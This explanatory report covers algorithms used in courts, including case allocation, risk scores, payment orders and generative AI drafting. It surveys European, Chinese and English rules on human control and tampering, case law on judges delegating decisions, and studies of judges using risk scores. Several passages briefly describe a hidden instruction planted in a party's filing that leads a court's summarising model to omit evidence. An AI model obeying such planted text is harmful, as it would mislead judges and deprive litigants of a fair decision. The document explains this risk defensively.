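# Human control, accountability and protection from tampering in the algorithms courts use

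## Algorithmic systems in courts and the two rules that govern them

Courts in many countries use software for work that judges and clerks once did themselves. Programs assign new cases to judges, estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, issue orders to pay undisputed debts, search case law, summarise files and draft text. An *algorithmic system* is any software that produces a score, ranking, allocation, summary, draft or recommendation for court work, whether it follows fixed rules or learned from data.

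Two rules recur in the laws and policies on these systems. The first is that an algorithmic system must stay under the control of officials who answer for the result. The second is that nobody without lawful authority may alter how the system reaches its output. Both come from rules much older than computers. The first comes from the rule that a judge may not leave the judgment to an assistant, and the second from the rule that a litigant may not pick the judge.

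### What goes in and what comes out

A case allocation system takes the details of a new case (its type, value and court) and data on the available judges, such as their specialisms, workloads and absences. It then outputs the name of a judge or panel. Some systems include a random draw so that nobody can know the name in advance.

Risk-scoring tools take facts about a defendant or prisoner, typically age and criminal record, and produce a number or a band ("low", "medium", "high") that a judge sees before deciding on bail, sentence or parole. Sentencing tools are similar. The AI Justice Atlas' *China* (2025), part of an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice, describes software for drunk-driving cases in which the judge selects factors such as blood alcohol level and damage caused, and sees the average sentence in similar past cases, which the judge may disregard. The High People's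 Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that also compares the judge's actual sentence with the predicted one and triggers a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold.

Creditors use automated payment orders when the debtor might not dispute the debt. The creditor enters the amount, the reason for it and the debtor's details, and the software generates and sends the order. Search tools take a query or a case file and list decisions or statutes. Summary tools produce a shorter version of the documents. Drafting tools use a large language model to turn a file and instructions into text that a judge can edit, such as a procedural order or part of a judgment.

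The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public register of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, most of them European. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 offer decision support, a category that includes summaries and compensation calculations. Fourteen do triage, allocation or workflow, and only two predict litigation outcomes. Many tools fall into two categories. Earlier entries were mostly ordinary digitalisation, while the new ones lean heavily towards language models.

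### Rules, scores and language models

Three techniques lie behind these products, and the differences matter because officials control each one differently and an intruder would attack each one differently.

In a rule-based program, a person has written every step, such as "if the claim is for €8,000 or less and the form is complete, generate the order." Anyone who can read the code and the inputs can work out why the program produced a given output. Someone can corrupt such a program by editing a rule or entering a false fact, such as that a certain judge is on leave. Random draws are harder to check because one result can't show whether the draw was rigged, so a checker also needs a record of how the draw ran.

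A statistical score comes from a formula whose weights a developer estimated from past cases. A common version adds up the weighted facts, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Someone then divides the probabilities into bands. If "high risk" starts at 0.50, a defendant who scores 0.45 falls below it, but moving the cut-off to 0.40 makes the same defendant high risk. An official cannot tell from a single score whether it is right, because a 45% chance is compatible with either outcome. Control therefore depends on testing error rates over many cases and on the judge's freedom to disregard the score. Someone could tamper with the score by changing the weights, the cut-offs, the training data or the facts a clerk enters about one person.

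A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. None of its code states a rule of law, and it can give different answers to the same question. It also produces "hallucinations", which CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) describe as invented information presented as fact. The official cannot detect these by reading the code and has to check the output against the original documents. There are also more ways to tamper with a language model, because the operator's instructions and a party's filing reach it as one stream of text, and a sentence planted in the filing can work as an instruction.

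### How widely courts use them

The available figures count different things (states, institutions, individual judges), so they do not add up to one rate of use.

The main figure for Europe comes from an October 2025 survey, reported in CEPEJ's guidelines, on generative AI, meaning systems that create new text or other content. CEPEJ approached 43 states and 33 replied, of which 46% reported that their courts used generative AI. Among the states reporting use, 74% mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% mentioned customised ones; states could give both answers. The most common uses were summaries and editorial help. No respondent mentioned numerical estimates of how a case would end.

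That 46% probably misses some unofficial use. In CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), which gathers country replies to the Consultative Council of European Judges, Finland replied that its judiciary does not use AI, but that some judges probably use it privately. French judges and clerks have no permission to draft with AI, apart from volunteers who began testing a state-run chatbot in early 2026, but France's reply treats covert use by some judges and assistants as certain.

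*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from a study population of 1,738 federal judges in the United States. In December 2025, 112 of them answered. More than 60% of these had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, while 38.4% never had. 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 24.1% had no official policy on AI in their chambers. The sampling error on the 60% figure is about nine percentage points either way, but the bigger doubt is whether the judges who replied resemble the 78% who did not.

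Brazil reports the highest figures for AI use. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reports that 94% of judicial bodies use AI, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies as a whole. In December 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported data from the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, showing that use among judges has surged and that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), São Paulo judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho says he moved to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on its huge, repetitive caseload. He also says that his team checks everything, though this is his own account of his office.

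There is much less data on the effects of these tools than on their use. CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way of measuring how the tools affect their courts, and it plans a report on digitalisation and AI in judicial systems for 2027.

CEPEJ's register contains no report of a fully automated decision without any human supervision. Estonia is not an exception, although many readers will think of it as one. In March 2019 *Wired* magazine wrongly reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Others repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and denies that the Estonian public sector ever had such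 a project "or even an ambition".

Estonia does have a heavily automated procedure for payment orders. According to the ministry's statement, one department of one courthouse handles it, and about half of all civil cases go through that department. Court officials carry out the procedure, while software monitors deadlines and generates and sends the documents, which need no signature. AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026) puts the ceiling at €8,000 and describes computer-generated orders that are sent automatically, based on what the parties supply. The rumour therefore had some basis, but generating an order from a form is very different from weighing evidence and settling a dispute. When the judges' council asked in early 2026 whether the Estonian judiciary uses AI, the answer was "Not officially yet", with selected judges testing it. According to the reply, full automation is expected only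 in the future, and only for standardised procedural questions such as formalities and some deadlines.

### Who may decide, and what the two rules require

An *authorised official* is the judge, registrar, clerk or other court officer whom the law empowers to take a given decision or operate a given system. Countries divide the work differently, but one pattern is common. Judges find the facts, apply the law and sign the judgment. Registrars decide formal matters such as fees and time limits, and in some countries payment orders. Clerks register filings, send out documents and operate the case management software. Court presidents and administrators decide how to distribute work and who gets access to which system.

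Authority of this kind covers only a particular decision. A clerk who may start the program that allocates cases has no authority to choose the judge, and a judge who has full power over her own cases has no authority to change the program's settings. People who are technically able to change a system may have no authority over any case. In Estonia, for example, the Ministry of Justice is responsible for the courts' IT systems, including AI.

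The first rule requires *human control*, which is an official's practical ability to understand, refuse, correct, override or stop a system. An *override* is a decision by an authorised official that departs from the system's output. A judge who may reject any draft but has four minutes per file has little practical control, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse. The rule also requires *accountability*, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain the decision or the system and bear the consequences if it is wrong. That may be the judge, the *provider* (which develops the system or places it on the market) or the *deployer* (which uses it and is usually a court or court administration). Under CEPEJ's guidelines, AI outputs are never binding and the state is liable for damage.

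The second rule forbids *outside interference*, an attempt to change a system's output by anyone who has no lawful authority to do so. "Outside" means outside a person's authority, so the person responsible may well work at the court. If a court president reassigns a case because the first judge has fallen ill, using a power the law gives her and giving written reasons, that is an override. If she instead has a technician adjust the workload figures so that the program picks the judge she prefers, she has interfered with the system, even if the same judge would have received the case through an override, and the record shows an ordinary allocation.

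Both rules protect *judicial independence*, which means that judges are free from external pressure by government, parties and private interests, and from internal pressure by other judges or court managers. The European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026) treats both external and internal independence as requirements of EU law, and notes that higher courts should not tell judges how to decide individual cases except through preliminary rulings and legal remedies such as appeals. Software can put either kind of independence at risk. A ministry that controls the allocation server could use it to put external pressure on judges. Jiangsu's deviation warnings would put internal independence at risk if a judge's superiors could read them, and the AI Justice Atlas lists better monitoring of judges among the goals of China's court technology.

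### One money claim from filing to judgment

Suppose a supplier delivers roof tiles to a builder, sends an invoice for €6,000, gets no payment and files a claim. The court in this example is a composite with more software than most real courts have, but each function is one that courts already use or that CEPEJ lists as suitable.

| Stage | What the software does | Who can step in | How someone could interfere |
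|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Extracts names and amounts from the claim and fills in the electronic form | A clerk corrects the entries or asks for missing papers | Files under a stolen login, or alters the data after filing |
| Payment order | Generates the order, sends it and tracks the deadline | A court official corrects an address or holds the order back; the builder objects | Changes the builder's address so that the order never arrives |
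| Allocation | Picks a judge by workload, specialism or random draw | A court president reassigns the case on grounds that the law allows | Edits the settings, or marks other judges as absent |
| Reading the file | Summarises both sides' documents and lists the disputed points | The judge opens the originals | Plants a *hidden instruction*, text that an AI system reads and a human reader does not notice |
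| Research | Returns earlier decisions on defective goods | The judge runs another search and reads the decisions | Changes the index so that some decisions never appear |
| Drafting | Produces a draft judgment | The judge rewrites it or throws it away | Alters the template or the standing instructions to the model |
| Judgment | Sends out the signed text and starts the time for appeal | The judge signs; a registrar stops a faulty dispatch | Swaps the file, or deletes entries from the *audit log*, the record of inputs, outputs, users, versions and changes |

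The case may end at the second stage. If the builder does not respond, the order typically becomes enforceable, possibly without a judge having looked at the claim. Human control then depends on the official who supervises the procedure and on the builder's chance to object, which a wrong address can take away.

In this case the builder objects because half the tiles arrived broken, and the claim goes to a judge. When a program assigns the judge, the parties see only a name. Only the audit log can show whether the program chose the judge properly, and only if the person who changed the settings could not also change the log.

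The judge has far more power over the summary than over the allocation, since she can ignore the summary. But suppose it leaves out the builder's letter about the broken tiles, either because the model made a mistake or because the supplier's filing contained a hidden instruction. The list of disputed points then omits the tiles, the research tool gets no query about defective goods, and the draft orders the builder to pay in full. Because each output is consistent with the one before it, the judge has no reason to override any of them unless she opens the file and finds the letter.

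## How court rules reserve the decision to a judge or other authorised official

The judge in the tile case could have rejected the summary, the research and the draft at any point. Rules on court software try to protect that freedom with five requirements. Judges may not delegate the decision to a system, and its output never binds them. They need not use the system or explain why they overrode it, but they must review whatever they adopt. The ban on delegation and the duty to review apply to the judge, while the other three requirements mostly restrain court presidents, ministries and software designers.

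### From "under user control" to specific duties

The European wording began as a principle about users in general. The last of the five principles in CEPEJ's 2018 European Ethical Charter is "under user control". Under this principle, justice professionals should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and they need not follow the result if their case has special features. Litigants should be told whether an AI tool's solution is binding, which implies that some might be.

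*Moving forward* (2023), the 26th opinion of the judges' council, the CCJE, applies the principle to judges specifically and reserves decisions to them, "explicitly and implicitly". The word "implicitly" matters because the council was less worried about machines replacing judges than about judges gradually losing the habit of finding and weighing evidence themselves. If that happened, it wrote, "What is intended to be supportive may thus become the de facto decision." It also warned that default settings and prompts can unintentionally narrow a judge's choices. The council still accepted that software might give judges an assessment of the merits or a predicted outcome against which to test their own conclusions, but said nobody should use technology to predict how an individual judge will decide.

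CEPEJ's guidelines of December 2025 cover only generative AI, but they are much more specific. Paragraphs 55 to 59 contain all five requirements and add that designers should not make a model as persuasive as possible. Under the guidelines, outputs "shall never be binding on judges", which closes the gap that the Charter left. Both the guidelines and the opinion are advisory, so their force depends on each country's own law.

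### What the requirements mean on a working day

The opinion says most bluntly that decision-making "cannot be delegated to or carried out by or through technology." CEPEJ reserves the decision, the legal reasoning and the assessment of evidence to the judge, and leaves "auxiliary or preparatory tasks" to software. The judge in the tile case may therefore ask software for a chronology of deliveries and emails, but she may not ask it which of two warehouse workers is telling the truth and adopt the answer.

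It is less clear how the ban on delegation applies to drafting. The guidelines foresee that in highly standardised procedures a system could propose drafts that incorporate the relevant case law, and such drafts contain legal reasoning. This is consistent with the ban only if the judge works through the reasoning again when she reads the draft, so the ban is only as strong as her review. CEPEJ seems to recognise this, because it wants AI kept away from new points of law, recently enacted rules, and questions of whether a statute complies with the constitution or a treaty, where a plausible draft would be most dangerous.

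The rule that an algorithm's output must never bind the judge is partly a requirement for the software. If a form suggests €4,200 in compensation, the judge must be able to type another figure, save it and sign. If a summary lists three disputed points, she may hear argument on a fourth. A court can formally meet the requirement by giving the output no legal force, but judges can still come under pressure to follow it. The CCJE feared that managers would set efficiency targets and then criticise judges who missed them. If managers set a target on the assumption that judges will accept most drafts, those drafts become close to binding even without legal force.

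CEPEJ's guidelines provide that use of the tool shall not "be mandatory" and that judges should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions at all. A judge could then read a file before seeing anyone's summary of it. But in another paragraph, which is in tension with this, CEPEJ recommends that judges should not have to activate the system themselves and that "its use should be predetermined by procedural laws."

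There is a sensible reason for that recommendation, since similar cases would be treated differently and unpredictably if judges could switch a tool on for some litigants and off for others. One way to reconcile the two passages is for the law to specify when the system runs and for the judge to decide whether to look at the result. That works for a summary or a suggested draft, but not for case allocation or a program that has already sorted the file, because the output takes effect before the judge can refuse it. The right to opt out therefore lets judges refuse advice but gives them little protection against software that runs the court's basic processes.

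Judges can face practical pressure to use AI even when they have no legal duty to do so. The São Paulo judge mentioned earlier says he owes his civil post to his willingness to use it.

Under the clause, judges "shall not be required to specifically justify their departure from proposals". A judge must still give the losing party reasons for the judgment, but she need not explain to her court president, or record in the software, why she disagreed with its draft. CEPEJ wants designers to remove any mechanism that pressures judges to explain such disagreements, which would exclude a pop-up that requires a reason before the judge can reject a suggestion.

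This is the most debatable of the five. Written reasons for overrides would help a court find errors in its tools and notice a judge who departs from the usual result for bad reasons. But if judges must explain only their overrides, disagreeing with the tool takes more work than agreeing with it, and a judge with a heavy caseload will notice the difference. The CCJE describes a further effect of tools that show how most judges decide. Each judge who follows the trend strengthens it, so the next judge sees a clearer norm. A court could avoid the unequal burden by asking for a short note on a random sample of cases, whether or not the judge followed the output, though it would still need to be careful about who reads the notes.

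**Review before adoption.** Judges should "thoroughly review all AI-generated outputs" before using them in a judgment or order. The guidelines require the judge to check that a summary faithfully matches the original, and to look up every authority in a draft and compare every stated fact with the file. Read strictly, this removes much of the time saved, since the surest way to check a summary is to read the document. Whether judges do these checks, and whether they catch the errors when they do, is a question for the experimental studies.

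### Where China and England differ from the European text

China's Supreme People's Court adopted several of the same requirements three years before CEPEJ did, in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 bars AI from deciding in the judge's place in any case, however far the technology advances. AI results are for "supplemental references only", and every user may decline AI assistance or stop using it. The Chinese text is at least as clear as the European one on whether a judge can be forced to use a tool, but it has no counterpart to CEPEJ's recommendation that procedural law should fix the use in advance.

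The differences lie in the surrounding articles. The same document requires courts to build AI support for every type of case and for the whole process, with targets for 2025 and 2030, and to encourage more staff to "fully participate". A judge may therefore refuse a tool that her court has been told to promote. Under Article 5 the results also serve as a reference for "judicial supervision and management", and Article 10 supports software that warns of deviations from adjudicative standards, as the Jiangsu platform described earlier does. No article exempts judges from explaining why they departed from a result. A Chinese judge can therefore have the right to override the system while her superiors receive a list of her overrides. European judges would have much the same problem if a court president could see the drafts they rejected, so CEPEJ's clause on justification protects independence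 more than the clause on binding force does.

The Supreme People's Court presents these tools as a way to make judgments uniform and prevent corruption. Corruption is a legitimate concern, since a judge who always departs from the norm in favour of the same law firm is a real danger. The dispute is over who should detect such departures. In the European model, the parties and appeal courts read a judgment's reasons and correct it if it is wrong. A deviation alert goes to management, and a judge can trigger one even after giving good reasons in full.

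England and Wales rely mainly on the judge's personal responsibility. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) quotes Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, as saying that judges are responsible "for all material produced in their name". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits the judiciary to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Its main audience is the senior judges and officials who run pilots, training and governance. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's strictest sentence: "Every AI output used in judicial work must be reviewed, verified and approved". The responsible judge must do this personally and "remains fully accountable".

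The word "every" makes this stricter than the CEPEJ rule, which applies to outputs that end up in a judicial act or decision. An English judge who uses AI only to build a chronology for her own reading must still check it. The statement also limits judges to approved products, which must keep data in the United Kingdom, protect it to enterprise standard and have web access disabled. According to Rose, the judiciary's pilots covered tasks including summaries, transcription, redaction and document analysis, and tested how much human checking each tool needs.

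A rule that demands this much checking can conflict with the main reason for adopting the tools. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), given in May, the head of civil justice predicted that AI would enter every aspect of judges' work and deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. The rule is compatible with those gains where checking is quick, as with a transcript that the judge can compare against a recording, but conflicts with them where checking means repeating the work.

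### When a judge delegates without admitting it

A judge is unlikely to write that a chatbot decided the case, so courts that suspect a judge delegated the decision have to infer it. They have started to disagree about how to do so.

The fullest discussion so far is in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused, and in March 2026 he ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father sought leave to appeal. The father challenged that order before three judges. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a note about faulty references in the acting judge's reasons. Judge Opperman's table of these references has twelve entries. They include wrong citations, quotations combined from different judgments, and a non-existent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA",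 which the acting judge had cited in five paragraphs. The court heard that none of the errors came from counsel.

All three judges upheld the order. Two found it unnecessary to discuss AI, and the third, Opperman, wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the fictitious case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to answer. Her remarks on delegation are therefore one judge's view on a point that did not decide the appeal.

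Opperman looked for reported cases in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had left the reasoning or the outcome to generative AI, and found none. From the guidance in those countries, she concluded that AI may assist a judge but may not become the decision-maker or the "verifier of last instance". AI may summarise, research, edit, help with administration and support drafting, as long as the judge verifies the output. Her example was Lord Justice Birss, who had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and called it "jolly useful". She would have found a breach of section 34 of the South African constitution if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". Section 34 gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court.

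The phrase "verifier of last instance" adds to the European texts by making the final check the one task reserved for the judge. If a judge wrote every word of a judgment herself and then asked a model whether the citations were right, she would, by Opperman's reasoning, have delegated that task.

Opperman then reconsidered the school order on real authorities and confirmed it. Four weeks earlier, India's Supreme Court had been much stricter in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which she quotes. The court said that a decision relying on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material had no direct bearing on the outcome. Under that rule, "Lubbe" alone would probably have made the school order void. Counsel for both sides in Johannesburg agreed that it was not.

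The Indian rule is simple to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it penalises litigants who did nothing wrong. A mother with a sound case would have to litigate again because of a citation she did not supply. The rule is also a poor test for delegation, because a false citation shows only that nobody checked it. The judge may have made up his own mind and then used a chatbot to embellish his reasons, or he may have let it choose the winner. A judge who hands over the whole decision and then removes the fake cases would go undetected. An arbitrator in Quebec had his award set aside because of this kind of inference. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, cites a report that the province's Superior Court treated hallucinated authorities as evidence that the arbitrator had effectively delegated the decision.

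Milo, a South African lawyer, also describes an older, more relevant test from a case in which he was the arbitrator's assistant. In 1999 the arbitrator had him write the first draft of an award, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his job to a clerk. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. The parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, and the test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues."

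Courts could apply that sentence to AI unchanged, but in that case the arbitrator had reached his decision before Milo wrote the draft. Milo worked from the arbitrator's own views and under his direction, and the arbitrator then restructured and edited the draft. A judge who uploads a file and asks for a draft judgment reverses that order. She reads a complete and fluent answer before she has formed her own, and her later edits cannot prove that she would have reached the same result unaided. A court that took the clerk test seriously would want judges to note their provisional view before they request a draft, which none of the five requirements covers.

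### When a score counts as the decision

European Union law instead looks at how people use an output and gives little weight to its label. The leading case concerned consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

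Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The request to the EU Court of Justice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone made the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA did not owe the loan applicant, OQ, an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it had never seen the formula.

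The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that companies could get around Article 22 if the law treated the score as a mere "preparatory act". The judges relied on the finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this finding came from the German court's description of lending practice, and that the least clear condition in Article 22 was whether a score can be a decision at all.

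CEPEJ allows AI to do preparatory tasks on the basis that the judge decides afterwards. After SCHUFA, calling an output preparatory does not settle whether it is the decision. If judges in a court refuse bail to almost everyone whom a tool labels "high risk", the same reasoning would treat the label as the decision, and a judge's signature on the order would make little difference. This extends the ruling by analogy. SCHUFA concerned a private company and lenders, and Article 22 allows automated decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A judge also hears the defendant in person, whereas a lender may know little more about an applicant than the score.

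How often a judge agrees with a tool also doesn't show whether she relies on it. If her bail decisions match the tool in 95 cases out of 100, she may be following it blindly, or she might have reached the same results without it, because most cases are easy and the tool is fairly good. The cases where the file and the score point to different decisions are more informative. If she goes with the score in nearly all of them, she is leaving the decision to the tool.

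The same problem arose in an older case that did not involve statistics. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024) describes how Spain denied a visa and entry to two Algerians, both married to Spanish citizens, only because German authorities had entered alerts about them, without reasons, in a shared police and border database. Spanish officials signed the refusals without checking what was behind the alerts. In 2006 the Court of Justice held the refusals unlawful because Spain should first have verified that the men posed a genuine and serious threat. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, described automatic reliance on an alert as "delegation of the decision to the authorities issuing the alert".

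The Court has since made the check compulsory for software that screens air passengers. According to Biltgen, a person must review each match individually, the authority must keep records of that review, and the reviewer's conclusion takes precedence over the software's result. The Court required this because five out of six people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. These cases concern border and police authorities, but they show that two of CEPEJ's advisory requirements, review before use and the freedom to depart from the output, are already binding law in a related field.

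Together, the cases suggest a workable test for courts. An output is still advice if the judge has access to the material behind it, has examined that material in the case at hand, and reaches a different result when the material calls for one. SCHUFA's lenders had no access to the weights, and Spain's officials received no reasons for the alerts, so both could only agree with the output or guess.

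### Routine acts and the case for full automation

This test seems excessive for many of the tasks registrars and clerks perform, such as checking whether a claimant has paid the fee, whether an appeal arrived within thirty days, or whether a debtor has replied to a payment order. If the rule leaves nothing to assess, a person who confirms the computer's answer only delays the result.

European guidance tends to favour automation in simple cases, though not consistently. The CCJE reported in 2023, without objecting, that some states already used automated procedures for small claims and simple procedural matters. It also accepted that software could pick out cases suitable for automatic processing. CEPEJ's guidelines suggest payment orders, standardised fines and undisputed wage claims for pilots, provided that all the evidence is in documents. But they would also "prohibit total automation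 of judicial decisions" and require a human to give final approval to every output, even in the most advanced phase. Whether the prohibition covers payment orders depends on whether national law treats them as judicial decisions. Estonia has kept court officials in charge of the payment order procedure.

Supporters of full automation can argue that software that applies fixed rules is the easiest kind to check, and that it applies a time limit identically to everyone. They can add that a tired clerk who approves 300 orders a day offers only the appearance of human control. In their view, the debtor's protection is the right to object and have a judge decide, which automation leaves intact. Article 22 is compatible with this view because it lets a legislature authorise automated decisions if the law also protects the person's rights and legitimate interests.

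Opponents reply that procedural acts are rarely as mechanical as they look. An appeal filed on day 31 is late unless the court sent the judgment to an old address or the appellant was in hospital, but a program that only compares dates will reject it either way. That rejection can end a case just as a judgment can. The right to object protects debtors only if they receive the order, understand it and act in time, and a debtor who does not object may not have received or understood it. Automating undisputed claims also gives court managers a reason to classify more claims as undisputed.

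Opperman reports that South Africa's judges resolved at their 2026 conference that a draft AI policy should separate administrative from adjudicative functions and specify the permitted and prohibited uses of AI. Until the policy exists, Johannesburg's acting judges are invited to consult British guidance and UNESCO's guidelines for courts. A list of permitted and prohibited uses is more useful than a general principle, but it would be a mistake to sort acts by the rank of the official, because registrars exercise discretion too.

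A better test is whether the act requires any assessment and whether a person can easily undo it. Software could accept a filing, calculate a deadline or issue a reminder on its own, because a mistake in the litigant's favour does little harm and a clerk can correct the rest. Refusals need more caution, so a court could let the program accept every appeal that arrives on time and send the late ones to a registrar, who would see any hospital letter explaining the delay.

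## What studies show about judges' control over algorithmic advice

All these rules assume that a judge who is allowed to reject an output will do so when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly on the risk scores that American judges see before they decide on bail or a sentence. Scores are easier to study than summaries or drafts because researchers can check the prediction against whether the defendant returned to court.

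Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* (March 2026) and separated three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge who keeps the final decision sees its advice. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next, since a tool that outperforms judges in a simulation changes nothing in court if judges ignore it. They conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

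### How good the advice is

The accuracy of a risk score is usually measured by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the tool scores a random person who reoffended higher than a random person who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reviews in which six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and sentencing tools in the larger studies had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75. At 0.70, a tool ranks about three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order, which leaves judges many errors to catch.

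A judge also has some means of catching the tool's errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal record. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the data, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. Letting judges override a score makes sense because they can take U into account, but noise can cause their overrides to make decisions worse.

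Direct comparisons of judges and algorithms give mixed results. In a 2018 study that the review describes, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model. The model could have cut missed court dates and other pretrial offences by up to 24.7%, or jailings by up to 41.9%. The real judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. But that model was built for research, and the simpler score that courts in Wisconsin tried out did worse than the judges.

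### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) traces the effects in data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. During the reform, the recommendations attached to the risk predictions changed while the predictions stayed the same, and that alone affected what judges did.

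Virginia's tool had a narrower purpose, which was to keep the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk out of jail and prison. From July 2002, if a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with similar defendants just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore responded to the recommendation, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative punishment received one.

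To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after courts began using it. The incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. They found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

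Part of the explanation is age. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. The judges were applying a sentencing principle that the tool left out, so it would be odd to call these overrides a failure of control, even though many would count as mistakes if judges were graded only on prediction.

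Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the tool, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. With Virginia's separate tool for sex offences, a high score could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet sentences fell overall after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. A judge who releases someone who reoffends may face a public backlash, but nobody can identify the prisoners who would not have reoffended if released.

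These figures reflect more than judges' decisions, because most felony cases in Virginia end in a guilty plea and prosecutors influence many of the sentences. Virginia's rules also let judges refuse the tool's advice without explanation, much as CEPEJ now recommends. Judges had to give written reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines, but for a low-risk defendant the guidelines allowed both diversion and the ordinary sentence.

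### Two randomised trials

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of how a risk score affects judges' real decisions. The researchers believe it was the first such trial. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit.

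The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases. Without a score, judges released 74.8% of defendants on a signed promise to return, with no cash bail, compared with 74.4% when judges had a score. Imai and colleagues called these data preliminary, but a later analysis of a slightly updated version is consistent with them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* whether the score made judges more accurate. This is hard to tell because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved without it.

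The researchers used random assignment to compare judges' error rates with and without the algorithm's score. When a defendant would stay out of trouble if released without bail, the judge either releases them correctly or demands cash unnecessarily. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, such defendants should make up the same share of both groups. Each additional correct release in one group therefore means one fewer unnecessary demand for cash, and researchers can count the correct releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' error rates. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by demanding cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

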